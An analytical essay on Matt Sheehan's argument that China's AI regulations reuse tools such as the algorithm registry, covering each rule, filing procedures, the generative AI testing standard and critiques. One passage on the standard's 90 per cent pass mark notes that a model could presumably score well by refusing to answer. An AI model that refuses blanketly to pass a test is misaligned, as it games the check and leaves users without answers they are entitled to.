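# Matt Sheehan's argument that China's AI rules build reusable regulatory tools

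## What Sheehan argued

China has regulated artificial intelligence one application at a time, with separate rules for recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese officials have in this way built regulatory tools, meaning procedures such as filings, tests or labels, that each new rule can reuse. The most important, in his view, is a government registry in which companies file information about their algorithms. He contrasts this approach with that of the European Union, which wrote one broad law, the AI Act.

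According to his website, Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, and he reads, writes and speaks Mandarin. His Mandarin matters because much of his evidence comes from Chinese state media, academic debate and conversations with people who advised on the rules.

Sheehan made the argument in stages. In December 2022, he and Sharon Du, then a junior fellow at Carnegie, published *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a short study of the registry's user manual in which they first described the registry as scaffolding. In February 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan added the comparison with Europe in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*. Sheehan gave the fullest statement of the argument in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, published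 on 10 July 2023, where he also announced a series of three papers. In the sequel, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, published in February 2024, he told the history of the first two rules and promised a "third and final paper" on the debates behind the generative AI rule.

That third paper seems never to have appeared. Sheehan's website lists the 2024 paper but no successor. Some of the missing material appears in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper that he wrote with Scott Singer on Chinese AI policy after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sheehan (2026) restated the thesis in June in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

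### The regulator and its three rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted all three of the rules on which Sheehan built his case. It dates from 2014. Its central job has always been the control of online content, and it has since extended its reach to cybersecurity and data policy. The three rules are these:

- **Recommendation algorithms**, meaning software that selects or ranks what a user sees, and in the Chinese rule also software that sets prices or assigns work: draft in August 2021, signature on 31 December 2021, in force from 1 March 2022.
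- **Deep synthesis**, the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video: draft in January 2022, signature on 25 November 2022, in force from 10 January 2023.
- **Generative AI**, which the CAC took up after the release of ChatGPT: draft in April 2023, final "interim" version in July 2023.

Sheehan's main paper came out just before the last of these became final, so it treats the generative AI rule as a draft.

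### Three features of the rules

Sheehan thought foreigners could set aside what the rules require and look at how officials had put them together. He found that the rules share three structural features.

China's rules regulate AI mainly through its algorithms, which companies must disclose. A government could instead regulate the training data, the computing power or the finished product's behaviour, and leave the rest to the developer. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, with separate filings for functions such as personalised recommendation and content filtering. Sheehan inferred that officials believe they must understand individual algorithms, and perhaps intervene in them, to regulate effectively. He noted exceptions, including the registry's requirement that companies disclose where training data came from, and a demand that output reflect socialist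 values, which concerns only the result.

Sheehan argued that the rules also give regulators tools and knowledge they can use in later rules. One tool is the registry, a standard form of disclosure that a ministry can write into a new regulation and adjust as needed. Officials also learn from working with companies. When CAC officials first met AI companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies' staff resorted to metaphors. Sheehan regarded such meetings as awkward and probably unavoidable. Officials learn what they don't know and get to know the main companies, and can then train or hire to fill the gaps.

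Finally, the approach is vertical and iterative. It is vertical because each rule covers one application or type of AI, whereas a horizontal law would cover most or all uses. It is iterative because officials issue a rule quickly and then correct or extend it with another. Sheehan's example is the deep synthesis rule. Its wording already covered machine-written text, but officials wrote it with deepfakes in mind, and within months of ChatGPT's release the CAC was drafting a new rule for almost the same applications.

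Regulation does not have to be vertical to be iterative. A legislature could pass a horizontal law and amend it every year, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought a horizontal law on such a fast-moving technology would fail unless legislators could update it in a similar way. Sheehan also did not expect China's approach to stay vertical. He headed this part of his paper "Vertical and Iterative—For Now" because the State Council, China's cabinet, had just announced work on a national AI law. He expected a capstone law that would draw together earlier, narrower rules, as the 2017 Cybersecurity Law had done for the internet.

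### What the scaffolding is for

The scaffolding image changed its meaning between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Sheehan and Du used it to describe what officials know. They argued that before the registry, the CAC had no picture of the country's influential algorithms. Even a basic picture would show officials where they lacked information and give them a basis for further demands on companies. Sheehan and Du compared this to the early internet, when the government's clumsy controls, which many observers had called futile, grew tighter as it learned how the industry worked.

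By July 2023, Sheehan was using the image more to describe drafting law. He wrote that the registry could make each later regulation easier to write, since drafters would not have to invent a new disclosure system. He and O'Shaughnessy had explained the reasoning a few months earlier. They argued that writing separate rules for separate applications risks having each agency start from nothing, leaving companies with a patchwork that is badly thought out and expensive to obey. A common tool counters this, whether it asks for different information depending on the application or sets one baseline for every regulated algorithm. Either approach would reduce officials' work and make the rules more predictable for businesses.

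This is a plausible mechanism, and Sheehan presented it as one, but he did not measure whether later rules took less time or effort to write. The dates above are also inconclusive. The deep synthesis rule, the first to reuse the registry, took ten months from draft to signature, while the recommendation rule that created the registry took four. The generative AI rule took about three, but after ChatGPT's release, officials had strong reasons to hurry that had nothing to do with the registry.

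In the 2024 paper, Sheehan added a different benefit, which comes from iteration. He wrote that rushed rules can look haphazard, but that regulators often intend them that way so they can see which interventions work and then build on those. Regulators could learn this way even if no two rules shared a form.

### Why other countries might learn from it

Sheehan argues that China's AI rules are worth other countries' attention because regulatory tools can be separated from their purposes. A disclosure requirement, a model audit or a technical performance standard can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another. A government that rejects all of the Cyberspace Administration of China's goals for algorithms can still find out from China's experience whether disclosure filings are feasible and whether officials learn anything from them.

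Sheehan made this argument to American readers in a 2023 article for *Foreign Policy*, where he wrote that the United States and its allies "can actually learn a lot" from China's approach. A Brookings commentary quoted the line. The article contrasted China's approach with a plan by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, for one comprehensive bill. Sheehan thought it almost impossible for a single law to solve so many poorly understood problems.

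The Glittering Eye's blog post *The Cafeteria Approach* objected that China has no independent courts, while American courts would obstruct a string of quick regulations at every step. It argued that Schumer was going for a big bill because he expected to get only one chance. The objection has force, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had partly conceded it in advance when they wrote that the better design often depends on how nimble a country's legislature is and how well its agencies coordinate. But it is a stronger objection to fast iteration than to shared tools. Their American example of something close to a shared tool was the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that regulators can draw on without a new statute each time.

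### Tracing a rule backwards

To explain where the rules came from, Sheehan used a method he called reverse engineering. He began with the finished text, broke it into terms, concepts and requirements, and followed each one back through what he called a policy funnel. The funnel has four layers:

1. Real-world roots, such as a new technology or business model that creates a problem.
2. The ideology of the Chinese Communist Party and the views of its leader, Xi Jinping, which define what counts as a problem.
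3. The "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over remedies.
4. The party and state bureaucracies, which write the rule.

Sheehan warned that ideas move back and forth between the layers. He found no sign that Xi had personally managed the AI rules, and placed most of the activity in the last two layers.

Sheehan's best example is a provision in the rule on recommendation algorithms that requires platforms to protect workers whose pay and schedules are set by an algorithm. This is an unusual concern for an internet censor. He traced it to a September 2020 article in the magazine *Renwu* about food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by software. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The evidence for the link is good, since advisers who had worked on the regulation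 told Sheehan that the article prompted the provision.

The origin of "deep synthesis" is less certain. The technology company Tencent promoted the term as a neutral substitute for "deepfake" in a May 2020 report, and state media had not used it before then. The CAC put it in the title of a draft rule in January 2022. Sheehan said he could not explain how the term came to be in the rule.

The last layer of the funnel bears directly on the registry. In January 2022, *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan 2022) described three bodies with rival approaches: the CAC with binding rules, a think tank under the industry ministry with tests and certificates, and the science ministry with ethics guidelines. The CAC's approach prevailed at first. The CAC wrote the drafts, consulted outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation, and brought in other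 ministries as co-signatories at the end. The registry therefore passed from rule to rule inside one agency. Its reuse by a ministry with its own habits and ambitions would be a harder test, which the three rules of 2021 to 2023 do not provide.

### The two attitudes he was answering

Sheehan argued against two common foreign reactions to China's AI rules. The first is that the rules are meaningless because the party can ignore its own law whenever it likes. In 2022 he had encountered a version of this view, that the rules were a "fig leaf" over mass surveillance. The second is that the rules are a move in a geopolitical contest. Schumer, for instance, called them a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting China write the rules of the road.

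He granted that both have some basis in fact. The party does stand above the law, and in 2024 he wrote that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies and none from the party-state. But he argued that the rules still change products. An engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told him in July 2022 that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. This shows that a company reacted, but not that riders were better off, and Sheehan reported anecdotal evidence that their work remained gruelling and precarious.

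Sheehan argued against the geopolitical reading by setting out what he took the officials' aims to be. The first and overriding aim is to make AI serve the party, chiefly through control of information. The second, which he thought outsiders overlook, is to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China. The third is to create conditions in which China can lead the world in AI itself. He ranked leadership in AI *governance* as a "nice-to-have". He argued that a country trying to impress the world would hardly have begun with a regulation on recommendation algorithms whose text never mentions artificial intelligence. Chinese policy analysts had also complained to him about China going first, because they had hoped to study the EU's law before writing their own.

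### The limits he put on the claim

Sheehan qualified his argument substantially. The rules' first aim is information control, so a tool that works well for the CAC may be working well as a means of censorship. No regulation is perfectly vertical or horizontal, and China's "vertical" rules are broad. One covers both social media feeds and food delivery waiting times. Iterating on the rules confuses the companies that have to comply, a drawback he said Chinese regulators accept. His most important qualification for the scaffolding image is that the information in the registry "may or may not prove to be useful" to regulators.

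Sheehan examined only national measures aimed explicitly and primarily at AI or algorithms, which left out the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and local rules on driverless cars. This scope sensibly keeps the subject manageable, but it also makes Chinese regulation look more like a neat sequence of targeted rules than it would to a company that has to obey all of it.

Sheehan's argument contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that later Chinese rules reuse tools from earlier ones, which can be checked in the texts of the rules. The second is that reuse makes regulation work better, by saving effort or by giving officials information they can act on. Showing that several rules cite the same registry would not establish this. The third is that China and the EU follow opposite designs. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had already weakened this claim in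 February 2023, when they counted the registry as a horizontal element in a vertical system. By that reasoning, the more tools the Chinese rules share, the less the two designs differ.

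## The algorithm registry and the first two rules

The texts of the first two rules show how much the drafters of the deep synthesis rule borrowed from the rule on recommendation algorithms, including its registry. It is harder to tell whether officials learn anything from the filings.

### The rule on recommendation algorithms

The rule covers much more than news feeds. Its definition, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, lists five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches, and dispatch work or make similar decisions.

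Sheehan sorts most of the duties into three groups. The first, on content, requires platforms to spread "positive energy" and have staff intervene in hot topics and top searches, so that what they promote fits "mainstream value orientations". The second gives users the right to switch recommendations off, to delete the tags a platform uses to profile them, and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. The third restricts business practices. Besides the protection for workers, it includes bans on using algorithms to obstruct competitors or to set unreasonably different prices for different customers.

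The content duties go back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao's software chose stories for each reader based on their interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on anyone. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, answered that month that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. State media kept up the criticism through 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan argues that the party objected because it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to software.

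The protection for workers came indirectly from the *Renwu* exposé on delivery riders. In July 2021, a month before the CAC published its draft, seven agencies led by the market regulator and the CAC told delivery platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The market regulator, which is also China's antitrust authority, then co-signed the final rule. Sheehan thinks it probably asked for the ban on monopolistic uses, which was missing from the draft. The final text also dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", as Toner and colleagues noted.

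### Where the registry came from

The registry builds on the filing systems (备案) that the Chinese government has long kept for construction projects, published books and the colour of cars. These systems usually record basic facts without giving officials the power to approve or refuse. The bureau that became the industry ministry extended the practice to non-commercial websites, and the CAC set up its own filing system for blockchain services in 2019.

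Sheehan traces the earliest public call for an algorithm registry to 2016. A student had died after undergoing bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that, without a registry, neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had tampered with search results for money. Sheehan also identifies a possible foreign source, New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which one expert pointed to when the CAC was consulting on the rule. The public parts of the two systems look alike, but New York's covers algorithms the government uses, while China's covers those of private companies. Sheehan does not say which source mattered more.

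This history supports the idea that Chinese regulators reuse procedures, since the registry was itself adapted from an older procedure. It also makes the AI rules look less distinctive, because filing is common in Chinese administration and the CAC might have required it whether it was writing narrow rules or one broad law.

### How a company files

Providers must file an algorithm only if their service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation, terms the rule does not define. The lawyers Wang and Yang, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide for companies, take the definition from an earlier CAC rule on security assessments. It covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular activity. They advise companies to read this definition broadly.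 The first filings suggest that this advice is right, because they included an algorithm that recommends articles on child-rearing and another that predicts when a parcel will arrive.

A filing then goes through these steps:

1. The company files its own details, and officials must approve these before it can file an algorithm, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government. It submits its business licence and names an employee who is responsible for the algorithm.
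2. It describes the algorithm. It must name each open-source and self-built data set used in training, give the source of that data, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information.
3. It uploads a security self-assessment, the report on the algorithm's risks that the company writes itself.
4. It identifies the product that uses the algorithm, with details such as monthly active users and protections for young people.
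5. It drafts a short description for the public.
6. Officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. The company must display the number on its website or app, with a link to the public description.

Under the rule, a company must file within ten working days of starting its service, report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days if the service ends. In serious cases, failing to file or filing false information can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a company like Tencent.

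Under these provisions, companies notify officials after launch, and officials must accept the filing if the materials are complete. Yet Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, call the Chinese system "pre-market approval". That description fits the separate process for large generative models better than it fits ordinary algorithms, for which their comparison lists only a procedural check. In practice, however, some app stores now require a filing number before they will list a new app, and for many companies that matters far more than the fine.

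### Weibo's hot search list

The CAC published the first batch of thirty algorithms on 12 August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*. The seventh was the "hot search" algorithm of Weibo, a social media platform, which ranks the topics attracting the most attention. A high ranking can turn a local complaint into a national story, so the algorithm is closely related to the party's central worry about recommendation algorithms.

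The CAC's list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), gives Weibo one row. The row contains the algorithm's name and type (ranking and selection), the company, the products that use it, a filing number and a sentence on its purpose, which is to rank popular content using data on what users search for, discuss and pass on. A longer public description adds a formula, which Sheehan and Du reported in words. Written out, it is:

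hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

A reader of this formula cannot work out why any topic is on the list. The formula does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, or what goes into the coefficient. Sheehan and Du remarked that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less guess the formula. Weibo's row in the CAC's list also does not mention intervention by staff, though the rule requires such intervention for hot search lists. Tencent, however, disclosed in the same list that its news app ranks important stories using "intervention strategies" (干预策略).

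Sheehan and Du learned what else companies submit from the registry's user manual, which contains screenshots of the filing pages. Weibo's full submission is secret, so the right-hand column below shows what the CAC asks any company to submit.

| | What the public sees | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, product, algorithm type, purpose, filing number | The same, with company documents and a responsible employee |
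| How it works | A brief description, such as Weibo's formula | Further pages on the algorithm's strategy and on its risks and their prevention |
| Training data | No separate entry | The name and source of each data set |
| Personal data | No separate entry | Whether inputs include biometric or other personal information |
| Security | Nothing | The self-assessment report |

Companies can choose to publish more. The video platform Youku (优酷) tells users that its search combines text matching with a neural network, and that its recommendations draw on their sex, age, region and viewing history. An outside expert would still need far more information to check how the system behaves.

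In 2022 the self-assessment was the biggest unknown. Sheehan and Du knew that companies had to upload one, but not whether it was cursory or thorough. Pi and colleagues later examined the seven official templates for different kinds of algorithm. The one for ranking algorithms, Weibo's type, covers reducing risks, protecting users' rights, managing content and keeping content diverse. Unlike the templates for generative AI, it has no requirements on the security of the model or its data. So a company in Weibo's position mostly has to explain how it controls content and treats users, which matches the aims of the rule.

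### What the deep synthesis rule inherited and added

The deep synthesis rule began with face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a television drama clip, and the video spread at once. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days and drew an outcry over privacy. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued a rule on online video and audio, which Sheehan calls "likely a slapdash response", with vague scope and requirements. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both deepfakes and recommendation algorithms on its list of matters needing legislation, and the CAC developed the two rules at the same time.

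The deep synthesis rule reused the recommendation rule's registry, its test for public opinion properties or social mobilisation, and its limit of ten working days. It also repeated the 2019 rule's ban on fake news.

The second rule's main addition to the registry was providers of "technical support", the firms that supply technology to the services people use. A company that sold face-swapping software to a video app now had to file too, and could no longer leave disclosure to the app. The existing form did not suit such suppliers, which may have no public product to describe, so the CAC had to create a separate filing process to reuse the registry for them.

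The other additions concern the content itself:

- **Labels.** Providers must put a digital watermark in everything their tools generate or edit, and a conspicuous label on anything that might confuse or mislead the public.
- **Consent.** A provider whose tool edits a person's biometric features, such as a face or voice, must remind the user to get that person's consent. The provider does not have to obtain the consent itself.
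- **Security assessments.** Providers must assess tools that edit biometric features, or that produce content which might involve national security or "the nation's image".
- **Review.** Providers must check both what users ask for and what the tool produces, with software or by hand.

Earlier rules had already required some labels. The 2019 rule required them on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning, and the recommendation rule required platforms to label any unmarked synthetic content they found before circulating it further. The deep synthesis rule required content to be labeled when it is made and extended the requirement to everything a tool produces. On labels, Sheehan's account of iteration fits the texts well, because each rule made an existing requirement more exact.

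The deep synthesis rule does reuse the registry, but a single bureau of the CAC appears to have drafted both rules, and the deep synthesis draft came out before the recommendation rule had taken effect. The drafters also didn't need to extend the registry to generated content, because the recommendation rule already listed algorithms that "generate or synthesise" among its five types. The first thirty filings included two of these, one for editing short videos on Kuaishou and one that turns speech into text in the office app DingTalk.

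The extension to suppliers has nonetheless had large effects. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. Suppliers of generative technology accounted for 20 per cent of the filings, or roughly 1,160, and companies offering generative services directly to users accounted for another 67 per cent. Seventeen of the first thirty filings were for personalised recommendations, but by 2025 all the non-generative types together made up only about an eighth of the total. Financial incentives may also explain part of the growth, since the city of Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

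On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the original database, at the same web address, with a single system for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. One reason the CAC gave in its announcement, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), was to make filing and searching easier for companies and the public. Until then, as Pi and colleagues found, anyone studying the registry had to download batches of Word documents and compile them by hand.

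### What officials can learn from the filings

Early reports left the impression that Chinese officials might be collecting companies' source code. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) said that the public list contained no code, but that it was unclear how much of their underlying software the companies had revealed. Caixin's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), which carried the same Bloomberg story, said under its headline that the CAC "for now requires only basic information". Four months later, Sheehan and Du wrote that nothing in the manual suggested that a filing gives the government direct access to an algorithm or its code, and other reporting supported them.

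The recommendation rule separately requires companies to give officials the "necessary" technical and data support during a security assessment or inspection. It does not mention source code, and it requires inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential. An official who wanted to look inside a system would have to rely on this inspection power, because the registry holds only what companies write about their algorithms.

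Companies have had to write a lot for the registry. Because it registers algorithms instead of products, one app can need several filings. Sheehan reported that one app, which he did not name, needed more than five. In the first batch, Baidu's main app appears under two filings, one for its hot search list and one for its search engine. One filing can also cover several apps. ByteDance's filing for its recommendation algorithm covered three, including Toutiao.

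More documentation does not help an official who cannot interpret it. The meeting at which company staff fell back on metaphors, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, was between ByteDance and the CAC. ByteDance's recommendation software had prompted the regulation years earlier, so one would have expected the CAC to understand it better than most.

Sheehan and Du took seriously the objection that such filings reveal too little. They wrote that if regulators received only the public versions, they would gain no meaningful insight into the algorithms, and they doubted whether even full disclosure could make complex machine learning understandable. They replied with the scaffolding argument, that officials can learn what to ask next even from limited filings.

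This is a reasonable prediction, but it needs evidence that officials went on to ask better questions because of what they had read in the filings. The separate templates for seven kinds of algorithm are consistent with it, since they show that someone at the CAC knows a delivery scheduler raises different problems from a chatbot. But the CAC could equally have learned this from the many outside experts it consults. The new process for technology suppliers is even weaker evidence, because a change in the law required it.

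Pi and colleagues defend the registry differently, arguing that thousands of records, even if individually poor, can show patterns such as which companies are active and how fast a technology is spreading. DeepSeek, for example, first appeared in the registry in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Such patterns are more useful for following an industry than for judging whether any one algorithm is safe. A regulator would also have had little reason to pick DeepSeek out in advance, when 76 per cent of registered organisations have filed only one algorithm. Pi and colleagues did not try to measure whether the registry works. They relied on public documents, could not observe how officials check what companies submit, and were unsure how well the authorities could verify it.

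Chinese legal researchers have similar doubts. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that disputes over the legal nature of filing have held the system back, and that the limits of what companies must disclose remain unclear. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a study of filings for generative AI, credits the system with gathering information but finds that the authorities do not fully carry out their duties under it. It proposes, among other things, a mechanism for sharing filing information between government departments. If departments still need such a mechanism, the ministries that co-signed the rules may be learning much less from the registry than the CAC.

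## Generative AI and the rules that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finished the deep synthesis rule. That rule's wording already covered chatbots, but the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, three months after the deep synthesis rule took effect.

Sheehan attributes the decision partly to the limits of labeling, one of the deep synthesis rule's main remedies for deepfakes. A label helps people who might mistake a faked video for a real one, but it does little about a chatbot's politically unacceptable answer, since the user already knows a machine wrote it. Language models were also becoming general-purpose tools, which the drafters did not have in mind when they wrote the rule. Finally, the rule covered only online services, so it did not apply to generative systems running offline.

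The only fault in the deep synthesis rule's wording was that it left out offline uses. For online chatbots, the CAC could have extended the rule, which already required a registry filing and checks on what users ask and what the tool produces. Its decision to write a new rule instead supports Sheehan's view that regulators would rather replace a badly fitting rule than defend it. But the deep synthesis rule had taken years to develop, and the regulators who wrote it found it inadequate within five months.

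### From the draft to the final rule

The draft rule, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. No developer of language models could promise either, because the models sometimes invent facts and learn from text scraped from millions of websites. Sheehan called the accuracy requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle. The final rule and Sheehan's paper, which discusses the draft, are both dated 10 July 2023. The rule took effect on 15 August, and a note later added to the paper describes it as "significantly less restrictive" than the draft.

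The English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows where the CAC made concessions after the draft. Providers no longer had to ensure that content was true, only to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable, and the CAC relaxed the duty on training data in the same way. The draft had given providers three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final rule still requires correction but sets no deadline. The draft had also proposed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final rule has none of its own. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

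The draft also required every provider to submit a security assessment and file its algorithms before serving the public. The final rule requires this only of services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation, which is the registry's usual test. Six other agencies signed the final version, including the national planning agency and the science ministry, which presumably cared more than the CAC about the industry's growth.

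The July version kept the bans on subversive and separatist content and the tools borrowed from earlier rules. Both versions refer companies to the 2022 rule for the algorithm filing and to the deep synthesis rule for labels on images and video, in about a sentence each. The CAC's new provisions changed the most between April and July. This is some evidence for Sheehan's claim that ready-made tools make a rule easier to write, though companies also had less reason to fight duties they already performed.

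### Testing models before release

Article 17 of the final rule requires a provider to file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". The filing goes to the existing registry. The assessment grew into a separate review of the model itself, usually called the model filing (大模型备案), a term that does not appear in the rule.

A national committee on cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, supplied the yardstick. It published a technical document in February 2024 that, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, set a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. A national standard based on that document took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by a Georgetown University research centre, describes its purpose as supporting "filing and registration management,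 testing, and evaluation". A provider that follows the standard works through these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting anything. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source.
2. It samples again after collection, and discards any source that exceeds the same limit.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification software or manual checks.
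4. During training, it treats the safety of the output as one of the main measures of quality. It may do this with a bank of test questions, which it runs again after each update.
5. It samples what the model produces. At least 90 per cent of the sample must be free of all 31 risks that the standard lists.

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the 2024 document, notes that the risks of bias, personal data leaks and copyright infringement are familiar concerns abroad, while the guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history reflects internet censorship. According to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, the test bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, which is consistent with the "thousands" Sheehan reports.

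Sheehan writes that models must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of the questions. The standard is looser, because it accepts any answer that contains none of the listed risks, whether or not the answer is right. A model could presumably score well by refusing to answer. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, since the standard requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

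Official documents treat the algorithm filing and the model filing as separate procedures. The Guangzhou city government's guide covers both, and the CAC's announcement of its new filing system in November 2026 lists generative AI and algorithms separately. They differ as follows:

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers | The security assessment in Article 17 |
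| Subject | An algorithm | A generative AI service and the model behind it |
| Timing | Within ten working days after the service starts | Before public release |
| Main content | A description of the algorithm and a security self-assessment | Vetting of training data and tests of the model's output |
| What officials decide | Whether the materials are complete | Whether the service may open to the public |

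The timing of the model filing depends more on practice than on the rule's text. The final rule dropped the draft's explicit requirement to submit an assessment before serving the public, but Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would let them launch.

Officials needed a second track, testing, alongside the registry because a company's description of its algorithm cannot show them what a chatbot will say about a banned subject, and they can only find out by asking it. This limits the claim about reuse, because Sheehan calls the generative AI rule by far the most impactful of China's AI rules, and its testing, rather than the registry, held up products. But the testing also grew out of an existing procedure. The April draft pointed to an older CAC rule on security assessments, the same one that defines "public opinion properties".

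### The tools in the rules of 2025 and 2026

Three later rules show how far the tools have travelled.

| Rule | Date and status | Inherits | Adds or changes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Published March 2025, in force since 1 June 2025 | Filing as a method | A separate filing for anyone who stores the face data of 100,000 people | The algorithm registry, labels and model tests |
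| Labels on AI-generated content | Published March 2025, in force since 1 September 2025 | Labels and the algorithm filing | Hidden labels in a file's metadata, and checks by platforms and app stores | Tests of the model |
| Human-like interaction, such as companion chatbots | Issued 10 April 2026, in force since 15 July 2026 | The algorithm filing, labels, security assessment and duties on training data | Yearly checks of filings, user thresholds and a testing sandbox | A numerical pass mark |

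The labelling rule fits Sheehan's account best. The deep synthesis rule had required labels but specified little about their form. The new rule distinguishes labels that people can see from metadata labels that software reads, and it requires platforms to check for the metadata labels when users upload content. A mandatory national standard sets out the formats. The rule also uses the registry, since companies must supply material on their labelling when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, traces the filing duties in the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling to the same 2022 provision.

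The facial recognition rule fits Sheehan's argument poorly. The CAC issued it with the police ministry, and it grew out of the law on personal information. Its filing goes to the provincial CAC office and covers how an organisation stores and protects facial data. The CAC was therefore willing to create a new filing when the registry didn't collect the information it needed.

The rule on human-like services draws on more existing tools than the other rules do. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* dates the draft to 27 December 2025, so the CAC took less than four months to finalise it. The rule covers AI that imitates a person's character and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. It excludes customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that do not do this. According to Latham & Watkins'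 *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, the new rule supplements the earlier ones, and providers must still comply with all of them.

In the final text, the CAC and four other agencies require providers to follow the 2022 rule for algorithm filing and say that officials will check the filed materials every year. The annual check addresses a weakness of the registry, where an entry could go untouched after the first submission. Providers must also send a security assessment to the provincial CAC office when they launch a covered service or add a covered feature, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores are now legally required to check that an app has its assessment and filing, as some already did.

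Officials use the assessment to collect new information about how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider recognises and handles a user in crisis. The rule's other duties have no counterpart in the registry. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must remind anyone who has used the service for two hours to watch the time, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears to be at risk of suicide. Providers file their paperwork through the older tools, but most of the protection comes from new provisions written for this product.

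The rule requires providers to have a system of ethics review, an element borrowed from outside the CAC's usual toolkit. Sheehan had associated this approach with the science ministry in 2022. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, report that ten government departments issued measures on AI ethics review that same spring. Latham & Watkins describe these measures as requiring ethics committees for risky AI work and expert review for some high-risk activities. Ethics review has thus moved from one part of the bureaucracy to another, while the registry has so far spread mainly through rules that the CAC itself led.

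Chinese authorities drew up about 20 AI-related regulations between June 2025 and September 2026, according to an official quoted in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). That is far more than the "over a half-dozen" binding national rules that Sheehan counted in June 2026, so the official's figure probably includes softer documents. The education, commerce and health authorities have also written guidelines for using AI in their fields.

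### Whether reuse makes regulation work better

In June 2026, Sheehan made his strongest case that the approach has worked. Chinese officials call it "small, fast, flexible" (小快灵) and leave many details to technical standards that companies and researchers help to shape. The organisations that drafted the testing standard, for example, include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

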